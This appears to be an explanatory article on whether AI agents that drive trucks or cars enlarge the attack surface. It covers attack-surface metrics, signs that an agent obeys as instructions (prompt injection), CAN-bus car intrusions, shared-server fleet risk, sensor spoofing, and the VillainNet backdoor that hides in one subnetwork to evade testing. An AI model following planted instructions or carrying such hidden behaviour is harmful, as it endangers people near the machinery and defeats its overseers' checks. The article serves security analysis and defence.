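# Do AI agents that act on physical systems widen the cyber attack surface?

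## What does it mean to say that an AI agent widens the attack surface?

A physical agent is an AI system that chooses actions and has machinery carry them out. Self-driving cars are the best-known examples. Others move pallets, pick parts out of bins or adjust the valves of a plant. All of them take in information about their surroundings, and people other than the owner can influence some of it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots that run on large AI models. It argues that the abilities that make these models useful also enlarge the set of inputs a robot may act on. This is the worry behind the claim that AI agents widen the attack surface.

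An attack surface consists of all the points at which an unauthorised party can put data into a system, take data out of it or control it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary similarly defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposed measuring it by counting the opportunities a system offers an attacker. Earlier practice had been to count bugs in the code or reports of vulnerabilities. A system with a wider attack surface therefore offers attackers more opportunities, but it doesn't necessarily have more flaws, and nobody may ever attack it.

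### One vehicle and its parts

For example, the driver of an older warehouse pallet truck stands on it, reads the next job off a tablet and steers. In a newer version, an AI agent drives the truck. It uses cameras to view the floor, shelf labels and signs, a microphone to pick up spoken instructions, and a radio network to receive orders.

The radio link, the camera image and the spoken instruction are entry points, the individual points that make up the attack surface. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker use an entry point, such as dispatch software that never checks who sent an order. An entry point may not have such a flaw. If the truck accepts orders only from the dispatcher's authenticated account, a stranger's orders have no effect.

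A trust boundary is a point where information enters a part of the system that treats it as reliable or bases a decision on it. The words on a sign cross a trust boundary when they pass from the camera software to the component that plans the route. Actuators turn signals into physical movement, and the truck's actuators are its drive motor, steering, brake and lift. The truck senses, decides and acts in a repeating cycle called the control loop. Each movement changes what the cameras record next, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, a small error at one step can feed into later steps and grow.

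A remote-controlled truck has the same actuators, but a person elsewhere makes the choices, so an attacker has to take over the command link or falsify the pictures the operator is watching. A truck with fixed automation, such as one that follows a painted line and stops when something breaks a light beam, responds to its surroundings, but its designers decided in advance which few signals count and what each one means. A poster on the wall therefore has no effect on it. A physical agent interprets much of its input while it is running and chooses its actions accordingly.

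Liu and colleagues describe the change in similar terms. Conventional robots mostly take structured goals, sensor streams and calls through fixed software interfaces. Robots built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text and images, may also read free-form instructions, text in the scene, retrieved documents, their own history and messages from other agents. Once this material enters the control loop, it can gain what Liu and colleagues call "physical authority". An attacker may not need to tamper with the motor controller if the model itself will issue the wrong command. The line between fixed automation and an agent is not sharp, since many vehicles combine a learned vision system with hand-written driving rules.

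Official usage is narrower. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems that combine at least one generative model with software that gives it tools, and that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It would not cover a truck steered by a learned system that is not generative. It does cover machinery, since one of its questions concerns agents' interactions with mechanical systems. It also separates flaws that agents share with other software, for instance in login checks or memory management, from risks that come with the model: hostile data during training or use, planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with.

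### Measuring an attack surface

Howard's method relied on an expert's judgment of which Windows features attackers tend to use. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) replaced this judgment with a procedure, and *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) formalized that procedure mathematically. Both papers sort the resources an attacker can use into methods, channels and data. Methods are the program's routines that receive data from outside or send data out. Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as a network socket. Data are stored items that both the system and the attacker can reach, such as a configuration file.

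Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort of using it. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do through the resource; for a method, the authors estimate it from the privileges with which the method runs. Effort is the work of acquiring the necessary access rights. The result is a set of three sums:

attack surface = ⟨ Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data ⟩

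In the trial on two mail servers, a routine with full administrator privileges (scored 5) that anyone could reach without logging in (scored 1) contributed 5/1, or 5. The same routine behind a login (scored 3) contributed 5/3. Cyrus had the smaller attack surface on methods (383.60 against 522.00) and data (66.50 against 72.13), while Courier had the smaller one on channels (2.25 against 3.25). The terms the report lists for Courier's methods add up to about 473.67 rather than the printed 522.00, but Cyrus is smaller either way. The procedure doesn't rank the servers overall, so an administrator has to decide whether methods, data or channels matter most on the machine in question.

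We can apply the same arithmetic to the pallet truck. The numbers below are invented, and applying the metric to cameras and microphones stretches it beyond the mail and file servers it was tried on. Damage runs from 1 (a wrong line of text on a tablet) to 5 (full control of the motors). Effort runs from 1 (walking onto the warehouse floor) to 5 (getting the key to the service port).

| Routine that receives outside data | Truck with driver | Truck with agent |
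|---|---|---|
| Job orders over the radio network | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2.0 |
| Motor settings through the service port | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0 |
| Signs and labels seen by the camera | – | 4 ÷ 1 = 4.0 |
| Spoken instructions | – | 4 ÷ 1 = 4.0 |
| Model updates through the service port | – | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0 |
| **Sum for methods** | **1.5** | **12.0** |

The sum for channels rises from 0.7 to 2.7 because the camera and the microphone are added to the radio link and the service port. The sum for data rises from 0.7 to 1.4 because the agent keeps a model file and notes on past jobs. The agent's truck has the larger attack surface on all three sums, and its sum for methods is eight times as large.

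But a stranger can also mislead a human driver with a false sign, a shouted instruction or a wrong job on her tablet, and she controls the same truck. The first count left these out because she is not software. If we include them, with the same damage and access values as for the agent, the driver's truck scores 2.0 + 1.0 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 11.0 against the agent's 12.0, which removes nearly all of the difference.

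That result looks wrong, and the reason is instructive. Effort in this metric means the work of gaining access. It does not include the work of misleading whoever, or whatever, is on the receiving end. An experienced driver may well ignore a sign that makes no sense. Suppose that fooling her takes twice as much work as fooling the model, and then suppose that an independent device limits any movement the agent orders to a damage of 1:

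| What the count includes | Driver | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| The driver's eyes and ears as well | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| The driver twice as hard to fool | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| The same, with a limiter on the agent's truck | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| The same, with a limiter on both trucks | 2.25 | 3.7 |

The order of the two trucks changes from row to row, even though neither has been hacked, because it depends on what we count as part of the system and what we consider a fair comparison.

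Manadhata and colleagues found a similar effect in real software when they compared two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, while varying the gaps between the numbers assigned to successive levels of privilege and of access. With a gap of 2 for privilege and 17 for access, Wu-FTPD had the larger surface, 444.6 against 349.7. With gaps of 17 and 6, the order reversed, 1,672.1 against 1,785.3. The two programs had almost the same number of entry and exit points, 109 and 107, so the weights determined which surface was larger. For the mail servers, with 239 points against 147, Courier had the larger surface under almost any weights. The truck example includes both cases. When the count is two routines against five, hardly any choice of weights would give the agent the smaller surface, but when it is four against five, the result depends on the weights.

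Manadhata and Wing use their attack surface metric only to compare similar systems, meaning versions of one product or products that do the same job. A large surface means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and more damage, but they say it does not imply many vulnerabilities. A survey of twenty system administrators and an analysis of 110 Microsoft security bulletins supported most of the metric's components, but the 2007 report left comparing finished measurements with real attacks to future work. The metric does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing.

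### The first boundary an attacker crosses

Liu and colleagues start from a different question, namely where an attack on a robot begins. They define an attack surface as the earliest boundary at which an attacker can directly act on one of the system's representations and make it untrustworthy. A representation here is any form in which the system holds information: a camera frame, a map, a plan, a motor command. They describe the flow through a robot as a chain:

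instruction, memory and observation → state → reasoning → plan → action → robot → physical world

In the warehouse, the agent's instruction is to take the pallets from bay 2 to the cold store. Its memory holds notes from earlier jobs, and its observation is the current camera picture. The agent uses these to build a state, a structured account of where the truck is, where the pallets are and which aisles are free. It reasons over the state and makes a plan to drive down aisle 5, up the ramp and into the cold store. It then turns the plan into actions, such as speeds and steering angles, which change the condition of the truck and then the warehouse around it. The loop repeats with the next picture. Some systems hide the steps between observation and action. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements, may never produce a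 plan that anyone could inspect.

An attacker could send the truck to the wrong aisle in several ways, and the survey's scheme assigns each to a different attack surface. If somebody hangs up a sign declaring aisle 5 closed, the camera reads the words correctly, but the truck follows the sign instead of the dispatcher. The attack surface is then the physical semantic environment, the meaningful things in the scene. If somebody shines a light into the lens so that the picture is false, the attack surface is the sensor. If somebody alters the truck's stored position, it is the world state, and the agent may then follow its instruction faithfully to the wrong place. If somebody changes the steering commands on their way to the wheels, it is execution control. These attacks do the same damage but need different remedies. Better image recognition, for example, would not prevent the first one,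 because the sign was read correctly.

The survey records the first trust boundary each attack compromises, its mechanism, its path through later stages and its final effect. It classifies a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) under the model and its supply chain if an attacker planted it before deployment, even if the trigger is an object that appears on camera months later. The scheme groups twelve attack surfaces into five layers: the supply chain, external information, the agent's decisions, networks and other robots, and physical execution.

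Other papers classify attack surfaces differently. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a method for testing the safety of AI agents, defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence the agent during execution, under a stated assumption about the adversary's access. Tampering with training data months before execution does not obviously fit this definition, although Liu and colleagues list it as their first attack surface. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that use software tools, groups entry points by stage of the processing pipeline.

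None of these schemes measures the size of the attack surface. Liu and colleagues found twelve categories useful, but another team could merge two of them or split one. Nor does the amount of research on a category show how dangerous it is. Of the 58 attack records in Liu and colleagues' survey, 29 involve sensors and 2 involve memory and retrieved context, but they warn that such counts reflect researchers' attention, not how often attacks happen. The trust-boundary definition does help prevent double counting in the warehouse example, because it requires deciding where each attack gets in before adding up entry points. One false sign then counts as one attack, rather than as separate attacks on the environment, the plan and the steering.

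### Four readings of the claim

The claim that an agent widens the attack surface can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

People who say that an AI agent widens the attack surface may mean that it adds entry points. In the metric this adds terms to the sum, as the truck's camera and microphone did. They may also mean that entry points take less effort to use. Someone who once needed the key to the service port, for example, can now hang up a sheet of paper instead. Or they may mean that each successful entry does more harm. The radio link for job orders is the clearest example. It existed before the agent and is no easier to reach now, but its damage potential rose from 1 to 4 once the orders went to an agent that drives. *SoK* reports the same effect in software, where agents hold overly broad permissions for mail, payments or cloud services, so a single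 misused call has large consequences.

In the remaining sense, an agent widens the attack surface if it lets an attacker reach more machines at once. If forty trucks run the same model or take their map from the same server, one compromise may reach all forty. The Manadhata–Wing metric scores one system at a time, so it would not capture this. Liu and colleagues treat the spread of an attack separately and distinguish compromise within one robot from compromise that passes between robots, through shared memory or across a fleet. If a fleet planner trusts every truck's reports as if they came from its own sensors, an attacker who controls one truck has a way to reach the others. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which sorts 284 attacks on AI agents from 98 sources, describes the same route in software, where one agent's corrupted output becomes an instruction or evidence for the next.

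These quantities can move in opposite directions. An operator might add three sensors to the truck and cut its top speed to walking pace, which would create more entry points but reduce the harm an attacker could do through each. Whether that counts as worse also depends on the expected attacker. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling risk in AI agents, therefore separates two measures. Weakest-link risk is the risk of the single easiest path, and the full attack surface adds up exposure over all feasible paths. In the first table above, removing the model-update routine would cut the agent's total from 12.0 to 11.0 but leave the easiest path unchanged. A security team that expects one opportunistic intruder would gain little from removing the routine, but a team facing a patient attacker who will try each path in turn has reason to do so.

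### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the case for the claim has four steps:

1. The agent reads more sources than the driver or the machinery it replaces.
2. Outsiders can write to some of those sources.
3. The agent lets what they write influence movement.
4. Nothing downstream stops the result.

If all four premises hold for the same source, an outsider can cause a harmful movement through that source. Suppose a truck's microphone is open to everyone but cannot affect steering, while its dispatch link affects steering but is closed to outsiders. The second and third premises are each met, but by different sources, so neither source lets an outsider steer the truck. To say that an agent widens the attack surface, we must also compare it with a human driver, who also reads signs that strangers can put up.

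Listing every input that can reach a decision in the same vehicle, before and after an agent replaces the driver, would test the claim about sources. If the vehicle had no more inputs with the agent than before, for example because the builder removed the tablet and the voice radio when the driver left, that would count against the claim. Liu and colleagues list new inputs that robots built on foundation models may read, but their list is not a survey of vehicles in service, where an owner may have switched half of those inputs off.

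Whether an outsider can write to a source depends on the outsider's access. A visitor in the loading bay, a supplier with a login and a thief with the model's internal parameters have very different access, and a result for the thief does not carry over to the visitor. A demonstration would confirm that outsiders can write to a source if someone with a stated, realistic level of access placed data there and the agent took it in. Signed messages, locked ports and closed sites would refute the premise for the sources they protect, provided they withstand attempts to bypass them.

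Testing the third premise requires trials that compare the truck's movements with and without the planted input. The mechanism most often in question for language-driven agents is what *Agents of Chaos* calls instruction–data confusion, in which trusted commands and untrusted content arrive together and the agent treats some of the content as a command. Prompt injection is the deliberate use of this confusion. For an attack through the instruction channel, Liu and colleagues require that the model accepts the malicious aim, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the machine is able to carry the plan out. Suppose that in 100 attempts the model accepts the aim in 80, produces a usable plan in 40 of those, and can physically execute 10 of the plans. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieved its stated aim, is then 80 per cent if the experimenter counts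 acceptance in text and 10 per cent if the experimenter counts the truck's movements. It would count against the premise if the movements stayed the same even though the planted input reached the model and the attacker tried repeatedly, adapting to each failure.

Tests of the last premise have to keep the vehicle's protections in place, including collision sensors, speed limits, a person at an emergency stop and ordinary physics, because many attacks that succeed in text fail when the arm cannot reach or a collision check stops it. A simulation without these protections can support the third premise but cannot test the fourth. The fourth premise holds for a vehicle if harmful movements get past its protections in realistic trials, and fails if the protections catch them. However, an attacker may also want the vehicle to stop. Liu and colleagues include attacks that freeze a robot or make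 it refuse to work, and a truck that brakes safely whenever somebody holds up a sign hurts nobody but does not deliver its load.

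## Where can an attacker get into a self-driving car?

Researchers took control of an ordinary car's brakes in 2010. Self-driving cars have most of the electronics that made this possible, so connected cars are the place to start. These exchange data with phones, cloud servers or other vehicles while a person drives.

### The network inside a car with a driver

A car contains dozens of electronic control units, small computers that each run one part of the vehicle, such as the engine, the brakes or the door locks. They exchange messages over internal wiring, most commonly a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) explains that this bus connects the brakes, steering and accelerator, and that an attacker who has already gotten into the car can exploit it to reach more of the car's systems.

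On a CAN bus, a unit broadcasts its message to every unit on the same stretch of wiring rather than addressing it to a particular one. A classic CAN message consists mainly of an identifier, which indicates what the message is about and how urgent it is, and up to eight bytes of data. Nothing in it proves who sent it. Suppose the parking assistant requests a steering angle in messages with the identifier 300. The steering unit will accept a well-formed message with that identifier even if a hacked radio sent it. When two units transmit at once, the more urgent message goes first, so a component that keeps sending urgent messages can also crowd out the rest.

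Carmakers limit an attacker's reach by splitting the car's wiring into several buses, connected by a gateway that controls which messages pass between them. The separation fails if an attacker can reprogram the gateway or any other unit that sits on two buses.

For *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues bought two cars of the same model and plugged a laptop into the diagnostic port under the dashboard, which mechanics use to read fault codes. From there they could stop the engine, lock individual brakes and keep the brakes from responding when the driver pressed the pedal. They repeated some of the tests with the car moving on a closed runway. The car had two separate internal networks, called buses, but its telematics unit, which handles the mobile connection, was attached to both. The team reprogrammed that unit from the less critical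 bus and used it to reach the more critical one.

A year later, much the same team showed that an attacker does not need to sit in the car with a laptop. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues found working ways in from outside through repair shop equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the mobile phone network. Each gave them control of the car's computerised systems. This answered the objection that someone with access to the inside of the car could just as well cut the brake lines. Nearly all the flaws were at points where one company's code met another's, and each company had made assumptions about what the other would check.

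Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek carried out the best-known attack, which they described in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015). They got into a Jeep Cherokee through Uconnect, its entertainment and communication unit, which had its own mobile connection and ran a service that accepted commands without a login. The unit's main processor couldn't send messages on the CAN bus, the car's internal network, but it could load new software onto a second chip that could, and this chip didn't check where the software came from. After replacing the chip's software, Miller and Valasek could send messages to the rest of the car from many miles away.

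The hackers controlled the wipers, radio and ventilation, and disabled the accelerator while a journalist was driving on a highway. They could disable the brakes only at low speed and turn the wheel only in reverse, because the control units rejected those commands in other conditions. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States for a software fix, according to TSN's *Не лише двигун і гальма*, a Ukrainian news report. Owners had to install the fix from a USB stick or go to a dealer.

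The Jeep attack needed a reachable service, a chip that accepted unverified software and a bus that didn't authenticate messages. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would have blocked this route. In a more recent break-in, specialists at Fortify Labs entered the systems of a BYD Shark 6 and obtained its location and data on phone calls, according to Focus.ua's *Програмне забезпечення автомобілів має сотні вразливостей*. The only vehicle functions they showed they could operate were the headlights and wipers.

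### Where the reported flaws lie

The flaws in the cars of 2010 and 2015 were in their onboard systems. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined where such flaws turn up now. Their study in *Software Quality Journal* covers 413 automotive vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. They took these mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database and compared them with research on the years 2010 to 2019.

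External applications (phone apps, websites and cloud services) had the largest share, at 36.2 per cent. TSN lists the next largest groups as processor-based and embedded systems in the car (23.5 per cent), telematics (14.8) and simulation software (8). According to New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, the external share was nearly three times that in the earlier research, which would put the older figure a little above 12 per cent.

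The external share of flaws can triple because external flaws increase or because other flaws decrease. If 13 of 100 flaws are external, the share reaches 36 per cent when external flaws rise to 49 and the other 87 remain. It also reaches 36 per cent when external flaws stay at 13 and the others fall to 23, which would mean cars had become safer. The published share alone doesn't show which happened, and it also depends on where researchers choose to look.

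*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) uses a separate dataset and places 321 flaws, 49.5 per cent of its total, outside the vehicle. Of these, 245 are in cloud platforms and the rest are in apps and charging points. The cloud platforms handle remote control, updates and authentication, and a connected vehicle communicates with 5.1 of them on average. The external share differs between the two studies but is large in both.

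The evidence on how dangerous the flaws are is mixed. In Swedish data from Basu and her colleagues, nearly 45 per cent of the flaws are rated high severity and another 16 per cent critical, compared with 5 per cent critical in an earlier study. The security company IOActive found the opposite trend. OODA Loop's *Car Cybersecurity Study Shows Drop in Critical Vulnerabilities Over Past Decade* reports that the share of flaws with critical impact fell from 25 per cent in 2016 to 12 per cent in 2022, and the share with a critical likelihood of exploitation fell from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. IOActive's comparison ends in 2022, when the Swedish data begin, and the two use different ratings, so both trends may be right.

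A severity rating also doesn't show that anyone has used the flaw. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*, a Turkish report on the study, notes that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Basu stresses that many flaws may not be exploitable remotely or give access to the driving controls, and that the study can't estimate how many cars are open to attack.

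Whether an attack on a car's software succeeds can depend on how that software is configured. Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) describes laboratory tests by researchers at Télécom SudParis, who scanned the operating systems used in current cars. Automotive Grade Linux had 1,203 documented flaws, the safety-certified QNX Neutrino had 56, and Eclipse S-CORE, a much leaner system, had 8. The counts differ partly because some systems include more software and partly because popular open systems attract more attention. The team then attacked three platforms through a protocol that car software uses to find available services. The attack took a service offline on Red Hat's AutoSD and on Tesla's software but failed on Android Automotive, probably because Android varies the port numbers it uses. The severity score was the same for all three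 despite the different results. The tests ran in software containers on a bench, without the carmakers' hardware protections, so even the two successful attacks may not work on a car on the road.

### What driverless operation adds

A self-driving taxi needs a system to choose its movements, another to send it to its next passenger, and someone to help when it gets stuck. Each of these has its own entry points for an attacker, although a modern car with a driver already has several of them.

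| Part of the system | Who can reach it | What a compromise would permit | Already in a car with a driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Anyone within view of the sensors; anyone able to change the model file | Choosing speed, steering and braking | Partly, in lane keeping and emergency braking |
| Maps | Map supplier, the operator's map staff, intruders on their servers | False lanes, speed limits or road closures | Yes, mostly as advice to the driver |
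| Remote assistance | Assistants, contractors, anyone with a stolen login | Bad advice, or direct control if the system allows it | No |
| Fleet dispatch | Operator's staff, linked booking services, customers within limits | Sending cars to chosen places or taking them out of service | In commercial fleets, where a driver gets the orders |
| Software updates | Manufacturer, suppliers, intruders in their build systems | Replacing software throughout the car | Yes |
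| Supply chain of trained models | Data suppliers, labelling firms, publishers of ready-made models | Hidden behaviour in the driving model | Partly, where the car uses learned vision |

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that takes in camera pixels and produces the path the car should follow. It does this without the separate modules and engineer-designed interfaces of classical self-driving software. A separate control system then turns the path into steering commands. If attackers can change the path, they don't need to send steering commands of their own. A gateway that blocks messages from the radio doesn't help, because the commands still come from the unit that is supposed to send them.

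The remaining place to intervene is where the network hands its path to the controller. Another program could reject an impossible or dangerous path there. In the PilotNet test cars, safety operators could also watch the path on a monitor, but a driverless taxi has no operator on board. Anyone who can put deceptive signs or signals in front of the car's sensors can influence the model, and many more people can do that than have a login.

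Some attacks on a self-driving car don't target its AI. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical intruder who reverses the controller's logic so that a car slows down when it should accelerate. The intruder would need access to the controller, and the attack would work in much the same way on a human-driven car with an electronic accelerator. A human driver would notice within a second or two and might reach the hard shoulder, although the journalist in the Jeep noticed at once and still couldn't accelerate.

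An attacker can mislead many self-driving cars by altering their maps, because these cars compare what their sensors detect with a stored description of the road. A car might ignore a false entry that its cameras contradict, but the cameras can't check every entry. If the map falsely marks a street as closed, the car won't drive there and so can't detect the error. A map that gives the speed limit as 80 instead of 50 is more dangerous where the car finds no sign to check it against. Some operators also use their cars' observations to correct the map, so a compromised car can supply false entries to the others.

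The standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, separates remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance the car asks a person for information or advice, while in remote driving the person controls the car. For example, a car blocked by a delivery van might ask an assistant whether it may cross the solid line. An attacker who had stolen the assistant's login could answer yes at a bad moment, but the car would still watch for oncoming traffic and brake. With a remote driver's login, the attacker could steer the car. The two systems may use the same radio link and the same office, so a list of entry points would show no difference between them, but they differ in damage potential, the numerator in Manadhata and Wing's metric.

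An attacker may also benefit from cutting off remote assistance. A car waiting for an answer will wait longer if nobody can reply, and many waiting cars will block streets. Designers have to decide what a car does when the link fails, and the safe choice for its passengers may hold up the traffic behind it.

The dispatch system has less control over each vehicle. It sets the destination, and the driving model controls how the car gets there. An intruder could still gather cars outside a fire station, leave passengers at the wrong address or read where everyone has been, without causing any unsafe manoeuvres. Human ride-hailing drivers would probably question an instruction for 200 of them to gather at a fire station. Anyone with an account already has a small part of the dispatch system's power, because they can summon a car. Attackers can also reach the office systems behind such services.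 *Connected and Exposed* (2025) cites a 2022 case in which researchers remotely entered internal systems of several carmakers through poorly secured interfaces and retrieved location histories and personal data from thousands of vehicles.

Updates are the widest of these routes, and cars with drivers already receive them. A manufacturer normally attaches a digital signature to each update, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the car rejects any update without a valid one. This protects against tampering on the way to the car, but not against code inserted before the manufacturer signs, because the harmful update then carries a valid signature. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a trade press article, reports that exploitable flaws are densest in these earlier stages: the systems that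 build the software, the stores that hold it and the servers that distribute it. It argues that companies sometimes treat these systems as office IT even though they are critical to safety.

A manufacturer's own engineers write only part of the software it signs. According to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, Basu and her colleagues scanned 20 open-source projects related to cars and found 827 vulnerable libraries (reusable code that many programs share). A vulnerable library in a project doesn't prove that any car runs an exploitable version. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies static analysers, which search source code for known kinds of mistake, to the open-source self-driving systems Autoware, Apollo and openpilot.

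Such tools are of little use on the trained model. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and a harmful set looks like any other. A manufacturer that buys a ready-made vision model or labelled training images has to trust the supplier or test what the model does.

### A backdoor in one subnetwork

*VillainNet* (2025) describes an attack that makes this testing harder. The attack targets SuperNets, large neural networks that contain many smaller ones sharing most of their parameters. The software can switch between these subnetworks while it runs. A car might use a small, fast subnetwork in dense traffic and a larger, more accurate one when it has more time. Oygenblik (2025), the paper's lead author, says in *VillainNet Accepted to CCS 25* that this switching makes deployment more flexible but "also creates a wider attack surface".

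The attacker interferes with training so that the model misreads any image containing a chosen trigger. An ordinary backdoor of this kind would spread to the whole SuperNet because the subnetworks share parameters, and a tester could find it in any of them. VillainNet's training procedure measures how similar the other subnetworks are to the target subnetwork and uses that measurement to keep the backdoor from working in them. The model then misbehaves only when the trigger is in the image and the target subnetwork is active.

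The attack caused misclassification about 99 per cent of the time on two SuperNets trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Reading traffic signs is part of driving, but the researchers did not test a model that steers. The 99 per cent figure also applies only once the attacker's conditions are met. On the road, an attacker would have to get the trigger in front of the camera while the right subnetwork was running.

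A tester had to sample 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If the tester picks subnetworks at random and each has the same chance *p* of containing the backdoor, the average number needed is 1/*p*, so an average of 66 means that about 1.5 per cent of the subnetworks contain it. The chance of having missed the backdoor after *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so with *p* = 1/66 the tester needs 197 samples to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

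Georgia Tech, where Oygenblik works, says in its announcement that the researchers consider checking infeasible when it takes 66 times the usual computation. That seems too strong as a general claim. If testing one subnetwork takes an hour on one machine, testing 66 takes less than three days and testing 197 takes a little over eight. A carmaker could fit that in before a major release, but not if each test took a week. Each test must also detect the backdoor in a subnetwork that has it, and the tester may not know what trigger to look for.

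The stronger limit on VillainNet is the access it requires. The attacker must be able to tamper with the model's training, as a supplier could, or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems. Nearly everyone who could hold up a false sign lacks that access, but an attacker who succeeds puts the backdoor in every car that receives the model.

### One server and 3,000 cars

Compare two fleets of 3,000 cars. In the first, each car has a 1 per cent chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. The second has cars that nobody can break into individually, but they take their software from one server, and that server has a 1 per cent chance per year of being compromised. The expected number of compromised cars is 30 a year in both:

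3,000 × 0.01 = 30 and 0.01 × 3,000 = 30

In roughly 19 years out of 20, the first fleet will have between about 19 and 41 compromised cars, or one every week or two. The chance that all 3,000 are compromised in the same year is 0.01 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, which is effectively zero. The second fleet will have no compromised cars in 99 years out of 100, and 3,000 at once in the remaining year. The second fleet's problem is called correlated compromise, which means the cars fail together because they depend on the same thing.

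Harm probably grows faster than the number of stranded cars, which would give an insurer reason to treat the two fleets differently. A city can tow away 30 stranded cars over a year without most people noticing, but 3,000 stranded on one afternoon would hold up ambulances. Suppose disruption grows with the square of the number of cars, so twice as many cause four times the disruption. The first fleet then has an expected disruption of about 930 units a year, even if all its compromised cars stop on the same day. The second has 0.01 × 3,000² = 90,000, nearly a hundred times as much. To match the first fleet, the operator would have to cut the yearly chance of a break-in at the server from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,700.

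Real fleets are mixtures, and the first fleet is an idealisation, because cars with the same software share its flaws even without a common server, as the Jeep recall showed. Also, not every shared system gives control over movement. New Atlas describes how unsecured cloud credentials at one supplier left location data from around 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles open online, but this didn't let anyone control the brakes. The same caution applies to a figure from Upstream Security, which sells vehicle protection. *Cyber Attacks on Autos Rises More than Tripled in 2024* (Auto Connected Car News, 2025) reports the company's finding that 60 per cent of incidents in 2024 affected thousands to millions of assets, but Upstream counts charging stations, apps and connected devices as assets along with vehicles.

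Splitting the fleet helps somewhat. If 1,500 cars use one server and 1,500 use another, and the two servers have nothing in common, the expected number of compromised cars is still 30, but the expected disruption falls by about half, to 45,450. But the chance that at least one server is compromised in a given year nearly doubles, to 1.99 per cent, and the operator has to keep two systems patched. A shared server also makes repair faster. Fiat Chrysler had to deliver its fix to 1.4 million Jeeps and other vehicles by USB stick and dealer visit. An operator that can send updates over the air can fix a flaw in every car within days, as long as it still controls the server.

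## Can an attacker steer a vehicle by deceiving its sensors?

Anyone near the road can put data into a car's system through its sensors, without the login, key or software flaw needed to get into the car's internal network or the fleet's servers. A camera has to take in light from whatever is in front of it, and a satellite receiver has to take in radio waves on a published frequency. The car can reject software that lacks a valid signature, but it can't check the light from a stop sign this way.

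Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal so that the system perceives something that isn't there or misses something that is. It has limits that a network attack doesn't. Liu and colleagues point out that the deception has to work at the available viewing angle, distance and lighting, and while things are moving. Signs like the false aisle sign in the warehouse are a different kind of attack, because a language model follows their words as instructions.

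### How false signals mislead a sensor

A vision model turns an image's pixel values into a score for each kind of object and outputs the highest-scoring kind. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model misread it. Very small changes can be enough, because their effects add up. Suppose an image scores 5 for "stop sign" and 3 for "speed limit", and an attacker finds 10,000 pixels where a slight change in brightness shifts the difference between the scores by 0.0003 toward "speed limit". Changing all of them shifts it by 3, which is more than the stop sign's lead of 2, so the model outputs "speed limit". Real models combine pixels in more complicated ways, but small changes add up in them too.

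An attacker on the road can alter a sign but can't directly edit the camera's image of it. The pattern added to the sign has to work from many distances and angles, so it usually consists of stickers or a poster that people can see and may take for vandalism. An attacker who doesn't have the carmaker's vision model can design the pattern on a public model and hope that it also works on the car, which researchers call a transfer attack.

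Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds puts a surface 30 metres away. An attacker can overwrite the real reflections by sending stronger false pulses. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) distinguishes injection attacks, which add false objects, from removal attacks, which keep the car's software from detecting real ones.

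Some vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. Their software lines up each scan with earlier ones to infer how far the vehicle has moved. False points can shift this alignment, so the vehicle miscalculates its position even if it has detected every obstacle.

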